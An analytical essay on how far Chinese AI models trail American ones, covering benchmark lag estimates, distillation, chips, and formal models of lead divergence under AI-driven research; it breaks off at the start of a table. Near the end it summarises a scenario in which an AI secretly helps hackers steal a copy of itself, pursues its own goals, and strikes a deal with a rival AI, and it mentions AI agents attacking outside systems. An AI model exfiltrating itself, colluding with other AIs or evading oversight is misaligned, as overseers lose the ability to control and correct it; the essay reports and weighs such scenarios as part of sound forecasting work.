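| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | DeepSeek | 3–6 months |
| Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | AISI | 4–7 months |
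| September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | Mozilla | 4 months |
| November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Ahmed | up to 9 months |

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance. The closest American match to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

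CAISI also charted each country's best models since early 2025. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, one reader, tomwong001, describes the chart as showing two lines with similar slopes, with the Chinese line six to nine months behind. These rough readings suggest that the lag stayed fairly steady for more than a year.

AISI tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released in August and November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network.

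### Private tests and public ones

V4 Pro looked much better in DeepSeek's own tests than in CAISI's. By DeepSeek's results, it was about as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's scores show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
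| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (natural sciences) | 96% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% |

The first two benchmarks in the table were held out, so developers could not easily have trained on their questions. V4 Pro trailed by more than 30 percentage points on both, but by no more than seven on the four benchmarks at the bottom. Part of this contrast comes from the ceiling on scores, since GPT-5.5 could hardly have done better on SMT 2025. But the gap was also small on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where there was plenty of room for higher scores.

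A developer can make a model look better by training it on problems like those in public benchmarks. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. Another possible explanation for the worse results is that Chinese models are weaker at the particular skills those tests measure.

Both CAISI and DeepSeek had an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary responded to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks. Someone who only needed help with competition mathematics would notice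 little difference between the models.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, also had very uneven test results. It came first in a front-end coding ranking, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot's own results showed K3 beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

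Government testers at CAISI then found a large gap in cyber skills. K3 scored 32.2 percent on tests of exploiting software flaws, against 76.2 percent for a frontier American model (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). CAISI warned that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was especially uncertain because it came from one benchmark with 41 tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models overall, and his best guess was six months (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*).

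### Which models, and how to match them

Epoch's average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, partly because American companies such as Meta have also released open-weight models, and the best one was not always Chinese. The two calculations also use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

Under these rules, a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by more than three months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.00. If GLM-5.1 had not quite reached GPT-5, it was eight months behind. If the two were equal, it was less than five months behind, because no American model clearly surpassed GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The 0.06-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

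For its four-month estimate, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months, much closer to CAISI's eight. The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from the private tests and from CAISI's decision to count from the release of the matching model.

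All of these estimates can also miss models that American companies have not released. If a leader tests a model privately for three months before release while the follower releases its own immediately, the measured lag will be three months too short. Governments can also narrow the gap between available models, without making the leader less capable, by removing one of the leader's models from public use. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 over security concerns.

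### Leaderboard percentages

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard. Many leaderboards use chess-style ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage doesn't measure how much less capable the Chinese model was, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any of the models.

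Bloomberg Intelligence has tracked the gap on another leaderboard, LiveBench. The gap was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By early October it had fallen to 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

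DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in that last comparison, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's score was only 3 percent lower, but its model lost about 14 percent more marks. It ranked sixth, with all five models above it within 2.3 points. The steady fall since May is good evidence that Chinese models have improved on LiveBench's questions, but they can still be several months behind when the gap in scores there is small.

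### A steady lag behind a faster frontier

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

The table shows how many points behind a follower is, given its lag and the speed of the frontier. The highest speed is hypothetical.

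| Lag | Frontier gains 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| 9 months | 4.5 | 10.5 | 21.0 |

At the current pace, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier moved twice as fast, a seven-month lag would eventually mean a gap of about 16 points. Mowshowitz made a similar point about Kimi K3, saying that the gap was fewer months than before but that the months were "denser".

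AISI's estimates of the lag also need to be converted from time to capability. The midpoint of its range fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. If frontier cyber capabilities were improving about 45 percent faster by 2026, the follower would have been as far behind in capability as in 2025.

The same conversion gives a longer lag for open-weight models than Epoch's headline estimate of four months. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

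*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that using a fixed set of benchmarks mismeasures the gap between open and closed models over time. It points out that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. Measured by the economically valuable work they can do, Chinese models have made more progress than a steady lag suggests.

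### Countries and companies

Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 through 2025 was American, but no American company stayed on top for long. By Epoch's count, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google overtook it in November, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google took it back in February 2026, and OpenAI passed it again in March. Some of these lead changes may not be real. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and the OpenAI model that overtook it scored 154.2, but each score was uncertain by several points.

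A country's lead is steadier than a company's because it depends on whichever company in the country is ahead at the time. If one American laboratory has a bad year, another is likely to release a better model within weeks. The best Chinese model has come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai at different times. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier.

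American laboratories resemble rivals that repeatedly overtake each other, while the United States and China resemble a lasting leader and follower. A Chinese company can overtake some large American ones while China as a whole remains behind. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of every model from Google and Meta. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

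### How knowledge reaches the follower

Knowledge about AI spreads more easily than knowledge about jet engines or chip-making. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson describe several ways this happens:

- Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- Companies learn from open-weight models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how R1 itself had been made.
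- A developer can send a rival's model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- A new product can reveal that an approach works, even if its developer keeps the method secret.
- Companies hire each other's researchers, and governments may steal models or designs.

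The example of Llama and R1 also shows that knowledge travels in both directions. A leader can use a follower's open-weight model to improve its own models, and the simple copying laws do not account for this.

American agencies have become more worried about distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Observers disagree about how much it helps. According to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, the White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, but some experts were sceptical. Mowshowitz thought that distillation was part of the explanation for K3 but nothing close to all of it. He attributed many of the model's gains to its 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the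 largest open-weight model so far.

Distillation may also make a follower look closer than it is. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post about an earlier Z.ai model, argues that distilled models do well on common tasks and benchmarks but worse on unusual ones. That would fit CAISI's results for V4 Pro, although training on benchmark-like problems would produce the same pattern.

### Chips, money and staff

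The United States has access to much more computing power than China. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

This five-to-one ratio affects the lag less than one might expect, partly because followers can reproduce a capability with less computing power than the leader needed. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative and the true fraction could be quite different. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. A follower that starts later can use methods that took the leader many expensive experiments to find.

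A company has to experiment to reach the frontier first. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas and makes those companies less attractive to work for. They pay roughly an eighth as much as American laboratories, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

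A few prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, so the movement of researchers to the United States helps the leader a great deal. The returnees may still have an outsized effect if they bring tacit knowledge about training large models.

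Arbel and Tokson think China's strength in electricity could become an advantage as AI grows. Qian disputes this kind of argument, saying that power cannot make up for missing chips. Chip supply does seem to be the tighter limit for now, since Chinese factories can make so few advanced chips.

### Does a faster leader speed up its followers?

Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often accelerates competitors instead of leaving them behind. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the model's performance showed that giving an AI system more time to reason could greatly improve its answers. Rivals then knew which approach to pursue, much as other governments knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

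They also argue that o1 shifted the competition toward better algorithms, where a shortage of chips mattered less. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography have lasted for decades, but attribute those leads to manufacturing and tacit knowledge, which AI developers depend on less.

The example of o1 is good evidence that a leader's success can speed up a follower, but weaker evidence that going faster fails to increase a lead. In Gan's copying law, a faster leader gives the follower more to copy, so the follower also advances faster, but the gap in capability still grows. Events after R1 fit this law better than they fit a steady closing of the gap. OpenAI released its next major reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, and by Epoch's measure no Chinese model had surpassed it by December.

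Qian argues, by contrast, that China is not catching up at the frontier. She says that people mistake Chinese ambitions and resources for capabilities, and that Chinese models have consistently been months behind in evaluations. This agrees with the estimates of the time lag, but a follower that stays months behind a fast-moving frontier is still improving quickly. For someone worried about what a Chinese model can do, that improvement may matter more than who is ahead.

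### The pauses of August and September 2026

If the follower keeps advancing, a pause by the leader should narrow the gap. Pauses at American laboratories in 2026 partly tested this. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools.

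The pauses, which came after AI agents attacked or probed outside computer systems, did not cover all American AI development. New American models continued to come out, so Kimi K3 fell in the rankings between July and September.

Later measurements of the gap conflict. The LiveBench gap had shrunk to 3 percent by October, but it had already fallen from 9 to 6 percent before the pauses began, and the last drop came with DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at four months. In November, Ahmed reported that it might reach nine months, citing tighter limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. He also gave scores of 65 and 47 for the two sides on Artificial Analysis's index, but these are not directly comparable with earlier scores because the index's method has changed.

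There is therefore no good evidence that the pauses narrowed the gap, though any narrowing would have been hard to see so soon. The frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or about half a point in two weeks. Even if every American laboratory had stopped completely for two weeks, the effect would have been much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Any effect on released models could also take months to appear, because a model released in September had mostly been trained earlier.

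The size of the lead now matters in the debate over whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found no clear answer. Under Gan's law, a seven-month lead could allow a pause of more than seven months if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, or less if they steal the leader's newest models.

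### Will the gap last?

Since early 2025, Chinese models' lag behind American ones has fit the definition of a stable gap only loosely, varying between about four and nine months without a clear trend. Over the longer period from 2023, the lag varies too much to fit, because Chinese developers did not surpass GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. On LiveBench the gap has been closing, so whether it counts as stable also depends on the measure.

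As with SMIC's processes, the lag changes partly because of when releases happen. Comparing the lags just after major releases removes some of this effect. R1 came four months after o1. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was about five months behind on Epoch's scores, and Mowshowitz put K3 about six months behind. These figures come from different methods, but they give little sign that China was about to catch up.

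It is too early to conclude that the lag has settled at a stable level. China seemed to get closer with R1 and the lag then grew again, but ordinary variation between releases could produce the same pattern.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, has forecast in *Foreign Affairs* a lasting "asymmetric bipolarity" in AI, with two dominant powers of unequal strength. Segal also describes AI as bipolar at present. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. The record since 2023 supports Kahl's description of the present better than his forecast, because less than four years of data can't show that the arrangement will last. A Chinese model that led on both public and private tests and kept that lead through several American releases would be strong evidence against the forecast, as would a Chinese lag that grew well beyond the 14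 months of early 2024.

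## Projections for AI that does AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to help develop new AI. If better AI speeds up this research, the leader could progress faster than its followers and turn a small lead into a large one. But followers can also use AI for research, and they may keep copying the leader. Nobody has yet seen how such a race develops, so projections depend on forecasting models with very uncertain inputs.

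### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma models two economic blocs whose AI can do any work that people can do. The leader can be ahead in three ways:

- Technology (X) is how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce.
- Deployment (Z) is how much AI labour a bloc puts to work.
- Hardware (H) is how much AI a bloc has the physical capacity to run.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.69 means a ratio of 2, and 1.39 means a ratio of 4. The leader starts with an advantage in all three that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the yearly changes are:

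change in X = λx·X + β·(the smaller of Z and H)

change in Z = ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·(Z − H, if Z is larger)

change in H = μ·Y + λh·H

Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. If λx is −0.15, copying and other forms of catch-up would shrink the technology gap by about 15 percent a year if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, a technology lead speeds up its own growth, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

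The other letters represent the effects of the gaps on each other. Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve the technology (β), and better technology encourages more deployment (ρ). Income pays for hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap Y equals X + Z when hardware is plentiful and X + H when it is scarce.

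### How a lead can grow without self-improvement

The gaps can grow even if each one would shrink on its own. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

βρ > λx·λz

In words, the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment has to be stronger than the combined decay of the two gaps. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, deployment can't grow faster than hardware, so the loop runs through investment instead. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, learns more from using it and earns more again. The gaps then grow if

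βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

The term λh + μ is the rate at which the hardware gap decays after reinvestment offsets part of the decay. Under this condition, scarce hardware protects the lead because the follower can't afford to build as much, although scarcity is often thought to limit a leader.

These conditions concern income, so they can hold even while the follower is catching up in AI models. Sytsma's example is DeepSeek's R1, which narrowed the gap in capabilities but not the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. The same reasoning could favour China, which has shown that it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale.

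### Is the "stable gap" scenario stable?

Sytsma illustrates the model with several scenarios, all with a six-month head start. The parameter values in the table are Sytsma's. The last column is a separate calculation from the model's equations, assuming that investment adjusts quickly.

| Scenario | λx | β | ρ | μ | Long-run change in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | halve about every 3 years |
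| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | halve about every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | double about every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | double about every 5 years |

Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling of the gap squares the ratio, so a ratio of 2 becomes 4 and then 16. The flywheel diverges about as fast as the intelligence explosion, but only if learning from deployment is very strong.

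Sytsma describes the stable gap as persistent but bounded over 20 years. However, the matrices in Sytsma's appendix imply that with plentiful hardware, the gaps would grow in the long run. All three λ values in this scenario are −0.15, and βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.15² = 0.0225. The long-run growth rate would be −0.15 + √0.08, or about 13 percent a year.

But hardware becomes scarce almost immediately, because better technology raises the deployment gap much faster than income raises the hardware gap. The technology and hardware gaps then follow

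change in X = −0.15X + 0.20H

change in H = 0.05X − 0.10H

The possible growth rates, r, solve r² + 0.25r + 0.005 = 0, so r is −0.228 or −0.022. The part of the gap that decays at 22.8 percent a year soon disappears. The rest decays at 2.2 percent a year, with a half-life of about 32 years. Hardware stays scarce throughout, since the deployment gap remains nearly twice the hardware gap.

In this scenario, the gap therefore closes slowly, and the only steady state is parity. After the initial fast phase, an income ratio of 1.5 would fall to about 1.3 in 20 years. If investment adjusts slowly, with 10 percent of capital wearing out each year, the gap's half-life lengthens to about 45 years.

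Small changes in the inputs can turn shrinking gaps into growing ones. If μ rose from 0.05 to just above 0.064, the gaps would grow without limit. Raising both β and μ by 20 percent would also make the gaps grow, but by only 0.4 percent a year. Over 20 years, such slow growth would be very hard to distinguish from a constant or slowly closing gap.

For the gap to settle above zero, the leader would need a permanent advantage. If this advantage added an extra 2 percent a year to its technology, for reasons outside the feedback loops, and the other stable-gap values were unchanged, the income ratio would settle at about 1.8. This is similar to Gan's copying law, in which the leader's faster research keeps replacing the part of the lead that copying removes.

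### What the simulations found

Sytsma also ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. About a fifth of the runs converged toward parity. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded:

| Head start | Investment response | Converging | Diverging, but under 100-fold by year 20 | 100-fold by year 20 |
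|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made the divergence more extreme but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged. If the blocs start with equal incomes, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to reach 100 times the follower's after 20 years.

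The diverging runs that did not reach 100-fold had an average income ratio of only 1.3 at year 20. Many would look like stable gaps to someone with only those 20 years of data, even though in the model they eventually grow without limit.

Self-improvement was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, the hardware loop drove 80 and the flywheel drove two. The flywheel was rare because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

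### How much the assumptions decide

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities that a given outcome will happen. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws should be positive. Within the ranges used for the other parameters, any positive λx is enough to make the gaps diverge, which is why most of the runs did.

It is possible to estimate what the results would have been with fewer positive draws. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of these reached 100-fold. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5 percent reached 100-fold and 56 percent converged. Reweighting the two groups gives:

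| Assumed chance that λx is positive | 100-fold by year 20 | Converging |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 45% |
| 10% | 13% | 51% |
| 0% | 5% | 56% |

If self-reinforcing technology is unlikely, extreme divergence should therefore be much less common than in the headline results. Some form of divergence would still be common, partly because Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1. There is no direct evidence for either range, but other ranges have some basis in history, such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build chip factories.

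The upper limit for λx comes from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of how much automation could speed up AI software progress. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The result was about 0.5 a year.

This calculation seems to mix up two kinds of growth. If the leader's software improves at a constant rate that is faster than the follower's, the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount each year. In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so the yearly increase keeps getting larger. The two agree only when the logarithmic gap equals 1, which means the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.7. With λx at 0.5 and no other effects, an initial lead of 10 percent would grow after 20 years to a factor with more than 900 digits. The model can show which way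 a self-reinforcing lead moves, but its later values in such runs are not realistic.

Sytsma notes that some diverging runs would settle at a very large but finite gap if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened. For example, suppose the natural log of the leader-to-follower ratio grows by 13.3 percent a year, but extra catch-up removes 2 percent of its square. The ratio would settle at about 770, or at 14 if the extra catch-up removed 5 percent of the square. Benhabib and Spiegel's work on countries suggests that copying can instead become less effective when the follower is far behind.

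### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma tested two responses that the follower begins when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its expansion of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached that gap.

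| Response | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several of the loop's links at once. It fails against self-improvement partly because of the size of the response Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so λx usually stays positive. A policy that cut the leader's research feedback by more, if one exists, could have a much larger effect.

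Acting earlier helped most when AI improved itself. In those cases, strong denial that began early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

### Is AI progress self-sustaining yet?

The model's results depend heavily on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the forces that slow it down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence from actual AI development on whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

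Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a model needs to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes this quantity 1.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5. This means that a 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
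- The response of research to capabilities is how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.

The last quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

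At 9 percent per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. AI would contribute to its own progress, but the acceleration would fade unless outside inputs kept growing.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent figure. If staff productivity only doubled, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold under either efficiency estimate.

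The 9 percent figure is also an average since early 2025, so it could understate the current effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite comparisons in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 Claude models.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one that describes whether an epidemic grows. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations. The number could pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress could be rapid while it is below 1, so fast progress alone would not show that AI research has crossed the threshold.

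### What could limit the feedback

Automated research may need computing power as much as it needs ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of its algorithms or the available computing power. Once computing power is the limit, better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more chips. If something like this is true, a leader in software could not pull far ahead of a rival with similar hardware, and an advantage in chips would matter more.

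AI may also speed up only some parts of research. For example, if a chip does useful work half the time, better programming can at most double its output. Progress on easy problems would produce a temporary "growth spurt" that slowed when the remaining problems became the bottleneck. A lead gained this way could shrink if the follower later had its own spurt.

Even if acceleration lasts, it might be limited to a narrow set of tasks, such as coding and mathematics, where AI can easily check its own answers. The leader could then have much better AI for those tasks without a comparable lead in income. In Sytsma's model, better technology raises the productivity of all work, so the model does not allow for this possibility.

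Economic growth could strengthen the feedback, however. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. If research feedback contributes 0.56, these economic loops would have to contribute 0.44 to reach the threshold. They leave the loops out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because large ones would act more slowly. The extended model supports Sytsma's point that investment can make a lead grow even when AI research alone does not.

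### Would faster progress make the lead unlimited?

Self-sustaining acceleration by one developer does not tell us what will happen to the gap, because its rivals may accelerate too. Even if a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the performance ratio rises as progress speeds up:

| Doubling time of the frontier | Ratio with a one-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 |
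| 6 months | 1.12 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 |

If doubling times kept getting shorter, the ratio between leader and follower would grow without limit even if the time lag between them stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power.

In Nelson and Phelps's second model, the ratio of the leader's performance to the follower's keeps growing as the frontier's growth rate rises. Copying at a constant rate would slow this growth but could not stop it. To keep the ratio bounded, copying has to speed up along with the frontier.

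AI that does AI research might help followers keep up with the leader. It could help them reproduce published results or work out how a new product was made, and a stolen model is useful as soon as the thief can run it. But a follower would still need time to build chip factories and data centres, and the leader could use AI to improve its security.

The same issue matters in an older dispute about "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor to take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that an actor could gain such a lead without a sudden jump in technology. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

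Kokotajlo was answering the view that trade and theft would spread progress among many projects, leaving several rivals only slightly behind the leader. On that view, coalitions of weaker actors could then balance the leader's advantage. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said that one of the original post's key arguments was "importantly flawed", so the post is weak support for its conclusion.

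Speeding up both research and copying does not by itself widen the lead. If copying sped up as much as research did, the follower's lag would shrink and the performance ratio would stay the same.

Sytsma also cites a 2025 argument by Davidson that differences in growth rates could let one country dominate through economic size alone. After 20 years, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would be 28 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 10 percent. The difference in growth rates would have to last for all 20 years, and whether it did would depend on diffusion and investment, which are also at issue in the rest of the dispute.

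### A scenario with rivals one month apart

Theft and politics could change a lead more abruptly than any of these equations allow. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a race in 2027 in which the American company OpenBrain is one month ahead of its two domestic rivals and more than six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company.

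OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals grows during the summer as its AI speeds up its research. One of them falls behind partly because it has its AI reason in a less efficient way so that people can still monitor the reasoning. In the autumn, OpenBrain's AI secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The US government then orders OpenBrain to shut the AI down because of evidence that it is pursuing its own goals.

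By early November, China is ahead. The American government responds by transferring most of OpenBrain's computing power to its main domestic rival, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead. The two countries then agree to pause AI research, largely because the AIs on both sides have made a deal.

The scenario's author chose the events that lead to each change of leader, so these changes are weak evidence of how likely leapfrogging is. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, thought its succession of upheavals and a treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still took it seriously because similar things often happened in the group's role-playing exercises. Those exercises show what participants find plausible, which is limited evidence of how real governments would behave.

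The scenario includes a risk that Sytsma's model leaves out by assuming that developers can keep advanced AI under control. In Sytsma's model, catch-up removes a steady share of the lead, but a single theft of a finished AI model could remove most of a technology lead at once. The leader would still have more computing power, so it might rebuild its lead, as it does in the scenario, if it could prevent the next theft.

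## How common stable gaps are

The five rivalries in the preceding sections include several stable gaps, as well as some that closed, some that widened and some that can't be measured well enough to classify. The table splits three of the rivalries because their parts had different outcomes.

| Rivalry | Time lag | Performance ratio | Period | What held or broke the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
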